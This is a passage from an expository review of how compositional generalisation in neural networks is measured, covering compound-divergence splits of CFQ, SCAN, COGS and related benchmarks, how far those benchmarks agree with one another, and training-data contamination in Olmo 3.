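where $G'$ ranges over the larger compounds that contain it there, and $P(G'\mid G)$ is the share of all occurrences of $G$ that lie inside $G'$. Suppose 60% of the occurrences of "directed [entity]" lie inside "Who directed [entity]?", and no other larger compound in the example has a higher share. The weight is then 0.4. A compound that always occurs inside the same larger one has a weight of 0, and a compound that occurs in many different surroundings has a weight close to 1. If a compound occurs several times in one example, the highest of its weights counts.

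### The divergence formula

Let $p_k$ be the share of item $k$ among all the atoms, or all the weighted compounds, in the training set, and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The Chernoff coefficient measures how similar the two sets of shares are, and the divergence is 1 minus this coefficient:

$$C_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha},\qquad D=1-C_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no item in common. Keysers and colleagues use $\alpha=0.5$ for atoms and $\alpha=0.1$ for compounds.

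Suppose there are only two items, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in training and 0.1 and 0.9 in the test. With $\alpha=0.5$ the coefficient is

$$\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}+\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=0.6,$$

so the divergence is 0.40. With $\alpha=0.1$ it is

$$0.9^{0.1}\times0.1^{0.9}+0.1^{0.1}\times0.9^{0.9}\approx0.125+0.722=0.847,$$

so the divergence is only about 0.15. Now keep the test set as it is and make the second item rarer in training:

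| Second item's share of the training set | Divergence at α = 0.5 | Divergence at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 0% | 0.68 | 0.87 |

With $\alpha=0.1$, most of the increase comes when the item disappears from training, because $p^{0.1}$ falls slowly as $p$ shrinks, from 0.79 at $p=0.1$ to 0.63 at $p=0.01$, but is 0 when $p=0$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, $p^{\alpha}$ approaches 1 for every compound that occurs in training and stays at 0 for the rest, so the divergence approaches the share of test compounds that never occur in training. A small $\alpha$ therefore makes the measure depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in training, and much less on how often.

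For atoms, the aim is to match the frequencies, so $\alpha=0.5$ is more suitable. Keysers and colleagues allow an atom divergence of at most 0.02. With only two atoms, this is roughly the divergence between a 60:40 mixture and a 40:60 mixture, so the limit allows some shift in atom frequencies. In the CFQ split they examined in detail, however, the atom frequencies were closely aligned, and every atom in the test set also occurred in training.

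### How the algorithm builds a split

The algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds one example at a time, alternating between the two sets to keep the intended size ratio. At each step, it chooses the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes an example, which reduces the risk of getting stuck with a poor split. The first example and some later choices are random, so different runs produce different splits.

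A split with the highest compound divergence the algorithm can reach within the limit on atoms is called a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split. Keysers and colleagues made three of these for CFQ, each with about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions, and compared them with simpler splits:

| Split of CFQ | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
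| No question pattern in both sets | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| No query pattern in both sets | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Longer questions in the test set | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Longer queries in the test set | 0.033 | 0.176 |
| Three MCD splits | 0.020 | 0.694–0.713 |

A pattern here is a question or query without its specific names and properties. Putting each pattern on only one side of the split hardly changes the distribution of compounds, because different patterns share most of their parts.

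The same measures apply to SCAN. The split in which "jump" appears only on its own in training has an atom divergence of 0.08, four times the limit. The split therefore changes how common "jump" is as well as how it combines with other words.

No single visible feature defines an MCD split, so its training and test questions look much alike. Some simpler differences remain, though. The average training query was only 73–84% as long as the average test query.

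Keysers and colleagues also advise against tuning a model's settings on examples from the test distribution, because the settings would then suit one particular shift. They tuned their own models' settings on a random split.

### What happened on CFQ

CFQ contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films, with some about families and companies. One is "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" Only 443 rules generate all the questions, but the corresponding queries have 34,921 different patterns. The most varied of the 11 earlier datasets compared with CFQ had 2,474 patterns.

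Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch to turn questions into queries, with placeholders such as M0 instead of names. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected query exactly.

| Network | Random split | Average over MCD splits |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% |

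They also built splits with intermediate compound divergences, in steps of 0.1, and found that accuracy fell as the divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits. The ratio of training length to test length accounted for only 11–22%, so the longer test queries can't explain most of the fall.

Every network failed in every run on the question "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" In one split, the training set contained 1,432 questions of the form "Did someone do this and that to M0?" and 909 of the form "Did someone do this to M0 and M1?", but none that joined two verbs to two objects. The predicted query left out the condition that the director had edited M1. The question combines the two familiar forms, and a person who understood both would presumably understand it.

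These scores come from 2019 networks with no pretraining, and they aren't evidence of how well current language models would do. Even at the time, a high compound divergence didn't make a task impossible. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020), Shaw, Chang and colleagues report 100% accuracy on the MCD splits of SCAN for several specialised methods, including their own, which induces a grammar from the training data. T5-Base, a general pretrained model with 220 million parameters, reached 15.4% on the same splits.

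### Does more data close the gap?

A training set of 96,000 questions might simply be too small. In *\*-CFQ*, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) used similar rules to generate much larger datasets, the largest with about 9.9 million questions. They trained transformers on between 10,000 and almost 900,000 questions, keeping the model size and number of training steps constant.

More data reduced the error rate at every compound divergence, but even with the largest training sets, the error rate at a divergence of 0.2 was about ten times that on a random split. On random splits, the improvement levelled off at around 100,000 to 300,000 examples, whereas at higher divergences the error rate was still falling at the largest sizes tested. Extra data may therefore help more when the test requires new combinations. The model's size was fixed, so the experiments don't show how far a larger model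 with more data could have closed the gap. Pretraining doesn't seem to have been enough to close it either, at least in 2020. Tsarkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which T5's accuracy also fell as the compound divergence of the CFQ splits rose.

They also enlarged the language and tested on random splits. Adding 191 grammar rules, mostly for new words and database properties, raised the error rate less than adding 17 rules, mostly for new sentence structures, did. As in COGS, new structures were harder than new words in familiar structures. When they added both kinds of rule, the error rate levelled off at about three times its original value.

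Training data from a wider language didn't always help on the original one. Adding questions from the wider language reduced errors when there were 10,000 original questions, but adding far more of them to 100,000 original questions made the model worse. When the original questions were repeated until they made up half of the training data, the extra data usually helped again. So the harm came at least partly from the smaller share of original questions, not from the content of the added ones.

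### Questions and queries that people wrote

DBCA as used for CFQ requires a record of the rules behind each example, which doesn't exist for questions that people wrote. One substitute is a template split. *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (2022) makes one for Spider, a dataset of English questions with queries in the database language SQL. It groups examples whose queries share a template, picks whole groups at random until the test set is large enough, and leaves the other groups for training. No template occurs in both sets, but the test queries may contain atoms that don't occur in training. The same paper computes "likelihood splits", which use a language model to put the less probable examples in the test set. Those splits test how models handle rare examples, whether or not they are rare because of a new combination.

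Shaw and colleagues adapt the MCD method by taking atoms and compounds only from the query, whose grammar is known even if a person wrote the question. In a query about US geography, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. They call the result a target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) split, because the query is the target that the model has to produce. They require every atom to occur at least once in training, instead of limiting the atom divergence as MCD does. Their algorithm starts from a random split, swaps examples until the split meets this requirement, and then keeps swapping pairs as long as a swap raises the compound divergence.

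They fine-tuned T5-Base on several splits of Spider and of GeoQuery, the set of geography questions:

| Dataset and split | Test examples with an unseen atom | Compound divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, random | 1.4% | 0.03 | 91% |
| GeoQuery, template | 0.9% | 0.07 | 87% |
| GeoQuery, length | 4.3% | 0.17 | 39% |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 0% | 0.19 | 54% |
| Spider, random | 6.2% | 0.03 | 82% |
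| Spider, template | 30.3% | 0.08 | 59% |
| Spider, length | 27.4% | 0.08 | 49% |
| Spider, TMCD | 0% | 0.18 | 61% |

The compound divergences are far below the 0.7 of CFQ. They also predict accuracy less well across different kinds of split. The length splits were the hardest in both datasets, though neither had the highest compound divergence. On Spider, the template split was about as hard as the TMCD split, though its divergence was less than half as large. Unseen atoms explain a little of this, since accuracy on the template split was 54% for test examples with an unseen atom and 62% for the others.

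A model may not learn an atom well enough from a single training example. Of T5's errors on the TMCD split of GeoQuery, 53% involved an atom that had occurred in only one training example. Other errors look more like failures of composition. The correct query for "how many states are next to major rivers" contains "major" followed directly by "river", a sequence that never occurred in training. T5 instead followed "major" with "intersection", as 28 training queries did, and produced a wrong query.

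### Ordinary sentences

Translation has no formal query to analyse, so *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2023) uses a dependency parse, which links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link. The atoms are the dictionary forms of words and the labels of the links. A compound is two words and the link between them. In "This seems to me to be a workable solution", one compound records that "workable" modifies "solution". An automatic parser does the analysis, so the method needs no hand-written rules for the text at hand.

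They applied this to English sentences from Europarl, a collection of translated European Parliament proceedings. To keep the calculation manageable, they ignored the 200 most frequent words and words that occurred fewer than ten times. They also simplified the weighting. If a word and its link occur with the same head word in eight of ten cases, the weight is $1-0.8=0.2$. They dropped every compound with a weight below 0.5, which left about 400,000 compounds.

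A random split of CFQ has a compound divergence of zero, but for a random split of Europarl it was 0.52 with 30,000 test sentences and 0.60 with 3,000. Many word pairs are so rare that they appear in only one of two samples from the same source. A random test set of natural sentences is therefore in-distribution by construction but still contains many new combinations. The change with sample size also shows that the formula compares the two samples rather than the processes that produced them.

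Moisio and colleagues then built splits with compound divergences of 0.10 and 1.0, both with an atom divergence of 0.01 or less, and trained transformers from scratch to translate into four languages. They scored the translations by their overlap with reference translations, on a scale up to 100:

| Target language | Compound divergence 0.10 | Compound divergence 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 54.2 | 50.1 |
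| French | 60.1 | 57.1 |
| Greek | 57.1 | 53.8 |
| Finnish | 50.5 | 48.3 |

The loss is consistent but small, between 4% and 8% of the score. A partly wrong translation still earns most of its score, whereas a CFQ query missing one clause counts as wrong, so the small loss doesn't show that translation systems of this kind compose well while the networks on CFQ did not. The test sentences also still contain many familiar word pairs, because the divergence of 1.0 covers only the compounds included in the calculation. Moisio and colleagues ruled out a difference in sentence length as the explanation for the loss, but they acknowledge that they haven't conclusively shown that the benchmark measures compositional generalisation.

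### Does the result depend on the chosen atoms?

The choice of atoms determines what a model must have seen in training and what may be new. In the question about the male film director, "edit and direct" is a compound, so a fair test can leave it out of training. If we treated it as an atom, it would have to appear in training, because every atom must be familiar.

Some datasets have natural candidates for atoms. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Yagcioglu, İnce and colleagues, 2024) uses 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes from descriptions of kitchen videos. A model might see "cut" and "celery" separately in training and "cut the celery" only in the test. But somebody still had to define these classes, and grouping the nouns differently would change which pairs are new.

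Translation benchmarks suggest that the divergence depends on the choice of atoms and compounds. CoGnition is an artificial benchmark whose test sentences contain new combinations of familiar phrases. Moisio and colleagues measured its compound divergence using their word pairs and found it was only 0.47, lower than that of a random split of Europarl. Its small vocabulary explains much of this, since common words have more chances to appear together in training. But the benchmark also combines longer phrases, so many of its new combinations may contain no new word pair. We still lack an experiment that splits one dataset several times with different atoms and compares the same models on the resulting splits. Shaw and colleagues suggest other definitions of compounds and other constraints on atoms as future work.

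Even with fixed atoms, the same divergence can go with very different results. Goodwin, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing*, wrote a grammar for CFQ's questions and used it to give each one a correct dependency parse. They then trained Stanza, a standard parser, on the original splits. The table gives the share of questions in which the parser got every link between content words right, next to the accuracy that Keysers and colleagues reported for producing queries:

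| Split | Parsing (Stanza) | Producing queries (Universal Transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| MCD1 | 96.6% | 37.4% |
| MCD2 | 71.4% | 8.1% |
| MCD3 | 56.8% | 11.3% |

The three MCD splits have almost the same compound divergence, but MCD1 was nearly as easy for the parser as the random split. MCD3 was the hardest split for parsing, and MCD2 was the hardest for producing queries. Part of the difficulty on CFQ also comes from SPARQL itself, because models in earlier work did better when they could produce a more compact version that followed the question's wording more closely.

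Goodwin and colleagues found that the three MCD splits had similar shares of sentence structures absent from training, at every level of complexity, so the share of new structures couldn't explain why one split was so much easier. Fewer than seven structures seemed to account for most of the parser's difficulty on these splits. Divergence is an average over all compounds, so it can stay the same while the few combinations that are hard for a particular model move in or out of the test set.

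## Do compositional benchmarks agree with one another and with natural language?

The hardest of CFQ's MCD splits varies with the model and the task, and separate benchmarks could disagree even more. If compositional generalisation is a single ability, a model that beats another on SCAN should usually beat it on COGS too, even if the scores differ.

### Six models on 18 splits

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, used six models to test whether compositional benchmarks agree. T5 and BART are pretrained transformers. A third transformer and two recurrent networks (LSTMs) were not pretrained. The sixth model, Neural-BTG, combines a parser with a neural network and was built for compositional tasks.

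They trained each model on 18 splits of four datasets. SCAN and COGS are synthetic, while people wrote the questions in GeoQuery and Spider. Each dataset has an ordinary random split as well as compositional ones, such as splits by length, template or compound divergence. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on five of the compositional splits:

| Model | SCAN, "jump" | SCAN, MCD1 | COGS | GeoQuery, TMCD | Spider, TMCD |
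|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 95.0 | 24.6 | 82.9 | 54.1 | 47.2 |
| BART | 0.4 | 0.4 | 78.6 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 1.1 | 56.1 | 37.9 | 7.5 |
| LSTM, reading in one direction | 0.4 | 5.9 | 21.3 | 35.8 | 4.6 |
| LSTM, reading in both directions | 0.0 | 12.2 | 14.8 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| Neural-BTG | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 36.9 | 5.5 |

T5 comes first on all five, but the order of the other models changes a lot. BART is second on COGS and last on SCAN's MCD1 split.

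To measure how well two splits agree, Sun and colleagues use Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the models two at a time. If $C$ is the number of pairs that both splits put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, then, leaving out ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The six models form 15 pairs. In the table's averages, seven pairs are in the same order on COGS and MCD1 and eight are in the opposite order, so $\tau=-1/15$, or about −0.07. The ranking on one benchmark is therefore almost no help in predicting the ranking on the other.

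Sun and colleagues call this correlation the concurrence of two splits. It averaged 0.22 over all pairs of splits, which means that two splits ranked about 61% of pairs of models in the same order, on average. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. Some of the disagreement is noise between training runs, since repeated runs on the same split had an average concurrence of only 0.76. Sun and colleagues therefore counted any concurrence above 0.7 as high, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits exceeded that threshold.

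Five of those ten pairs combine a random split with a compositional one. For example, the random split of GeoQuery has a concurrence of 0.83 with the TMCD split of Spider. The ranking on Spider's compositional split may therefore largely reflect how well the models turn questions into database queries, which a random split already measures.

Testing different kinds of composition does not seem to fully explain why the splits disagree. Splits of the same kind on different datasets had an average concurrence of 0.32, slightly below the 0.38 for different kinds of split on the same dataset. For length splits, which Sun and colleagues compared on all four datasets after making one for COGS, the average was 0.16. The highest value was 0.54, between COGS and GeoQuery. The lowest was −0.09, between SCAN and GeoQuery, so a model that does well on longer geography questions may do badly on longer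 SCAN commands.

These figures are rough because they are based on only six models. Swapping two adjacent models in one ranking changes $\tau$ by 0.13. On SCAN's "jump" split, five of the models scored below 0.5%, so their order there is mostly chance. But Sun and colleagues found no overall relation between how hard two splits were and how well their rankings agreed, so very low scores probably don't explain the general pattern.

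The results are a good reason not to treat a score on one benchmark as a measure of general compositional ability. They are weaker evidence that no such ability exists, because each score also depends on things that have little to do with composition.

### When training stops

Kim and Linzen trained their COGS models with early stopping, which ends training when the score on a validation set stops improving. Their validation set came from the same distribution as the training data. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) turned off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else. The transformer's accuracy on the generalisation set rose from 35% to 65%, and with better settings it reached 81%.

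Nearly every reasonable model soon gets close to 100% on the validation set, so validation accuracy can't show whether the model is still improving on new combinations. Csordás and colleagues tried three ways of scaling the vectors that represent words and positions. All three reached 100% on the validation set, but they reached only 62%, 78% and 80% on the generalisation set. Similar changes raised accuracy on PCFG SET from 72% to 96% on the systematicity test and from 50% to 85% on the productivity test.

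Position encodings also affect how well transformers generalise to longer outputs. A transformer usually learns a separate code for each absolute position, and it tends to learn that outputs end at the positions where they ended in training. Relative encodings record how far apart two tokens are. On SCAN's usual length split, where no training output has more than 22 actions, switching to relative encodings raised accuracy from 0% to only 20%. When the training data included outputs of up to 26 actions, the same switch raised accuracy from 21% to 100% in a transformer that reused the same weights in every layer.

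The difference between the two cutoffs shows that the usual length split tests more than length. With a cutoff of 22, some combinations disappear from the training data, and commands containing them make up 80% of the test set. A model may fail on such a command because the command is long or because it contains a missing combination.

Researchers have no obvious way to choose the settings. Keysers and colleagues advised tuning on a random split, but results on such a split don't show whether a model will score 62% or 80% on the generalisation set. Csordás and colleagues discovered this problem only by looking at the generalisation set, so their 81% may be slightly too high. They recommend using a separate validation set of new combinations and keeping harder ones for the final test.

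### What the output looks like

COGS tests whether a model understands a sentence by requiring a formula in one exact notation. *ReCOGS* changes the notation but keeps the meaning, and finds that this changes accuracy substantially.

The smallest change removes the "x" and the underscore from each COGS variable, leaving only the number that distinguishes it from other variables. Some COGS tests use a name such as "Paula" as the object of a verb after introducing it only on its own. With the extra symbols gone, the transformer's accuracy on these tests rose from 62% to 81%. *ReCOGS* suggests that the symbols had strongly biased the model towards writing "x" after a comma, because in the training formulas a comma is followed by "x" 44,846 times and by "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times. The same deletion didn't clearly help the LSTM.

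Position numbers also cause problems, because long sentences need numbers that never occurred in training. *ReCOGS* joined up to 3,072 pairs or groups of existing training examples into longer ones and renumbered their variables. This added no deeper nesting, but it exposed the models to high numbers and long outputs. Accuracy on deeper nesting then rose well above the best published results. Much of the apparent inability to handle nested clauses was therefore a problem with length and numbering.

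Subjects with modifiers, as in "The cake on the table burned", are a more complicated case. The original training data attach modifiers only to objects. *ReCOGS* tried several additions:

| Addition to the training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Some objects moved to the front: "The box in the tent Emma was lent" | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus filler words such as "um" | 8.7% | 20.5% |
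| Verb phrases as modifiers of subjects and objects: "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| The same, written in the formula like "on the table" | 88.7% | 82.7% |

Moving objects and adding "um" change only where the modifiers occur, so the improvement in those rows shows that unfamiliar positions were part of the problem. In the last two rows, the training examples show the model that subjects can have modifiers, and in the final row they also use the notation that the test requires. The largest gains came with this new evidence about grammar, so *ReCOGS* seems to go too far in attributing the earlier failures mostly to the way COGS names its variables.

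The original test may also have been unfair. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test should give models enough data to support the generalisation it requires. Subjects and objects behave differently in many languages, so a learner that had seen modifiers only on objects might sensibly conclude that only objects can take them.

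Some features of the notation make COGS easier. The revised benchmark replaces the position numbers with random ones and accepts any consistent renaming of the variables. Models did worse with random numbers, which suggests they had been relying on word order to tell entities apart. On subjects with modifiers, the LSTM averaged 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%.

A notation can also become easier by losing part of the meaning. An earlier version of COGS without variables represents "A zebra needs to walk" as

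$$\text{need}(\text{agent}=\text{zebra},\ \text{xcomp}=\text{walk}(\text{agent}=\text{zebra})).$$

This formula doesn't require the two zebras to be the same animal, so it would also be true if one zebra needed a different zebra to walk. According to *ReCOGS*, the high scores on this version are therefore partly illusory.

### Words the model already knew

COGS controls how often a word like "hedgehog" occurs in training and in which grammatical role. That control fails for a pretrained model, because its pretraining data almost certainly includes sentences about people seeing, liking and feeding hedgehogs. We can restore the control by replacing the controlled words with strings that don't occur in the pretraining data, such as "bahufowu".

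T5-Base, fine-tuned on ordinary COGS, gets 83% of the generalisation set right, but only 64–69% with invented strings. This suggests that familiarity with the words accounts for 14 to 19 points of the original score.

But the loss seems to come from the invented strings themselves and may have little to do with composition. T5 got 70–78% right on new sentences in which the strings kept the role they had in training, and did about as well (74–80%) on the tests that gave them new roles.

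The result changes if each controlled word becomes a single new token, whose vector the model must learn during fine-tuning. T5-Base then scored at most 32%, and did much worse on the new roles than on the old ones. A smaller T5 scored 28% with full pretraining and 75% with none. A fully general rule for objects would work however a noun was encoded, so this is evidence against the models having learned one. It is less relevant to ordinary use, where the model receives an unfamiliar word as a sequence of familiar pieces.

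In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that even models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on program code, generalised better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made generalisation worse. Something about the structure of language and code seems to transfer, even when the vocabulary is different.

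Sun and colleagues extended the invented-string test to GeoQuery and to SCAN's "turn left" split. Accuracy fell sharply for the pretrained models but not for the others, so replacing the words again changed the models' ranking. The concurrence between an original split and its altered version ranged from 0.23 to 0.69. Controlling the vocabulary did little to make different benchmarks agree, as average concurrence among the affected splits of COGS and GeoQuery rose only from 0.63 to 0.66.

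### From synthetic to natural language

Sun and colleagues' comparison also gives some evidence on whether results from synthetic data carry over to questions that people wrote. Concurrence between a synthetic and a natural split averaged 0.19. Pairs of synthetic splits agreed about as poorly, averaging 0.22, while pairs of natural splits averaged 0.54. But the natural datasets, GeoQuery and Spider, both involve producing database queries, so their higher agreement may reflect the shared task as much as the natural language.

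A model's failure on synthetic data can be misleading. Neural-BTG got only 12.3% right on SCAN's random split, where every model without a parser scored over 94%, but it got 79% right on GeoQuery's random split, about the same as the LSTMs. Its near-zero scores on SCAN's compositional splits are weak evidence about composition, because it hadn't learned the basic task.

Success on SCAN can also mislead, because a method can exploit the regularity of its 20,910 commands without being able to handle the variety of questions people ask. Shaw and colleagues' specialised methods did far better than T5-Base on SCAN's MCD splits, but T5-Base still got more than half of the examples right on the TMCD splits of GeoQuery and Spider. Citing this study among others, Csordás and colleagues say that methods inspired by SCAN have brought only limited gains on other datasets.

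Natural language also requires a model to interpret some phrases by their context, which SCAN's grammar rules out. In "She spilled the beans on the carpet", a translator can usually translate "spilled the beans" word by word. In "She spilled the beans about the merger", the phrase means that she revealed a secret, so it has to be translated as a whole. The translator can't tell which reading is right until the end of the sentence. A test that requires a phrase to give the same result alone and in context, like the localism test in PCFG SET, would penalise a translator for handling both sentences correctly.

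Verna Dankers and two co-workers examined this conflict in a case study of machine translation. Sun and colleagues cite them for the view that researchers should study compositionality "in its natural habitat". In natural language, a model also needs knowledge of the world. For example, grammar alone doesn't settle who has the telescope in "I saw the man with the telescope". A benchmark in which every sentence has one correct formula doesn't test how a model would resolve such ambiguity.

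The best argument for synthetic tests is that they let us find out why a model failed. *ReCOGS* could delete two symbols or renumber the variables and still have the right answer to every question. A failure on Spider might come from an unfamiliar column name, an ambiguous question, a mistake in the reference query or a new combination, and it's hard to change one of these without affecting the others. Synthetic tests only have this advantage if somebody checks the alternative explanations. Csordás and colleagues did this for COGS, showing how much early stopping contributed to a score of 35% that had seemed to reflect a limitation of transformers.

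Synthetic and natural tests have a concurrence of 0.19, so neither kind can replace the other. Synthetic tests are better for explaining a particular failure, and natural tests are better for predicting how well a system will work for its users.

### Fine-tuned models in 2026

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on four of these benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the correct output token by token. Reinforcement learning has the model write complete answers, here eight for each question, and makes the better ones more likely. In the simplest version, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it is entirely correct and 0 otherwise. They used supervised training as a warm-up because reinforcement learning was unstable without it.

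| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| CFQ, average of MCD splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

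Reinforcement learning helped on every test, usually by a few points. A more detailed reward, which gave partial credit for the right elements and structure, did about as well.

The gain seems to come mainly from choosing better among answers the model could already produce. When Fu and Liu drew one answer per question on SCAN's length split, a supervised model was right 11.0% of the time and a model trained with the simple reward 18.6%. When they drew ten and counted a question as solved if any answer was right, both reached 23.8%. On CFQ's MCD3 split, drawing ten answers instead of one shrank the gap from almost four points to 0.1. The supervised models' wrong answers also contained more of the three-token sequences common in training, so these models seem to have fallen back on familiar patterns more often.

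These models still make errors on long outputs. With the detailed reward, Llama's outputs on SCAN's length split contained 98% of the required actions and matched 92% of the required structure, position by position, but only 23% were entirely correct. A single missing repetition makes the whole output wrong, so exact-match accuracy may understate how close the models are to the rule.

Scores on CFQ have changed the most since 2019, when the best network trained from scratch averaged 18.9% on its MCD splits. On COGS, the fine-tuned models score 81–84%, about the same as T5 in 2021 and as the small transformer that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch. Since a model can reach 86% on COGS without solving any structural case, the overall score doesn't show whether larger models have made progress on new structures. The two fine-tuned models are also small and old by 2026 standards, and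 their results don't show how well a much larger model would do with only instructions and a few examples in its prompt.

### Composing calls to a model

Composition can also happen outside the network. A harness is the program around a language model that controls what text each call to the model contains and what happens to the reply. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness called the Recursive Language Model (RLM). It keeps a long document outside the prompt and lets the model write code that splits the document, sends the pieces to fresh calls of the model and combines the answers. If the task is to sort thousands of questions into categories, each call can sort a few, and a longer list only requires more calls.

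Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with reinforcement learning on short versions of six long-document tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often improved on the short tasks but much less on the long ones. With the RLM harness, its results on long tasks rose along with those on short tasks. Training also carried over between subjects when the same strategy worked for both, for instance from finding passages in a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems.

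The benefit of training on short tasks carried over less well to tasks that needed other strategies. On eight harder benchmarks, this training raised the RLM's average from 15.3 to 22.3, but the same model scored 22.6 without the harness or any extra training. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, went from 46.1 to 48.5. Supervised training on synthetic tasks raised it to 58.5, but Zhang and colleagues had designed those tasks to call for the same strategies as the eight benchmarks. So the system could apply a known way of dividing up a problem to new material, but had more trouble finding a new way.

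They also chained four tasks together, so that the model had to solve each one to receive the next. The model trained on synthetic tasks solved 55.2% of the chains. Hinting that the model should hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered the success rate to 47.2%, while training the model to do so raised it to 77.5%. The model could already solve the individual tasks with 97.5% accuracy, but it had to learn how to combine them.

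Zhang and colleagues attribute the successes to each call being "locally in-distribution" even when the whole task is new. Liang and colleagues similarly argue that a model can solve a new chain of operations if every step is familiar enough. But Zhang and colleagues call an input "in-distribution" if the model can reliably solve it, whether or not it resembles anything in the training data, so it is nearly a tautology that a model does well when its calls are in-distribution. The explanation is more informative where they measure familiarity separately. The code and instructions the RLM wrote for long tasks closely resembled those from successful short ones, and on the sorting task the individual calls stayed about as accurate as before.

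## What is new to a model trained on much of the web?

A researcher who trains a small network on SCAN can list every command the network has seen, and can therefore test it on commands that differ from its training data in a known way. Outsiders can't list what most large language models have seen, because developers train them on trillions of words and rarely publish the data. Before outsiders can test how these models handle unfamiliar items, they have to find out whether a test item differs from the training data at all.

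### Familiar from one stage and new to another

Training also happens in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest, uses a broad collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then uses examples of instructions with good replies, and later stages reward replies that people prefer or that a program can check. Because each stage has its own distribution, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define OOD separately for each one. In one version of their definition, an input $x$ is OOD for stage $k$ if its probability under that stage's distribution falls below a chosen threshold:

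$$p_{\mathcal D^{(k)}}(x)<\tau_k.$$

In their example, a request for code in an unusual format may resemble much of the pretraining data but none of the instructions from fine-tuning. If the model fails, it probably knows enough about code but can't follow the instruction, so more pretraining on code is not the obvious remedy.

The definition still requires someone to choose the thresholds and decide which stages matter for the task, so it is better for finding the cause of a failure than for measuring how new an input is.

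A later training stage can also undo some of the benefit of an earlier one. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that supervised fine-tuning and training on people's preferences improved results on new examples like those in the fine-tuning data but made models less robust on other data.

### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

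Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few recent language models with public training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched these data for semantic duplicates of benchmark problems in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). A semantic duplicate has the same underlying logic as a test item but different wording. A training problem can also be a duplicate if the test item is a special case of it, but not the reverse.

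One test problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a binary string. The training data contain the well-known exercise of finding the largest sum of any unbroken run of numbers in a list. If we count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the test problem is a special case of the exercise, though the two share almost no words.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, for duplicates of benchmark problems. They embedded each text and each problem, and took the 0.1% of texts closest to each problem as candidates. For each problem and each training dataset, a language model judged 100 of these candidates, and a stronger model checked the pairs it accepted.

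The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. The closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so a search that checked only that text would have missed most of the problems with duplicates.

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage. The developers had reported the model's ZebraLogic score, which rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during this stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. The developers have since corrected the error.

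### How reliable is the judge?

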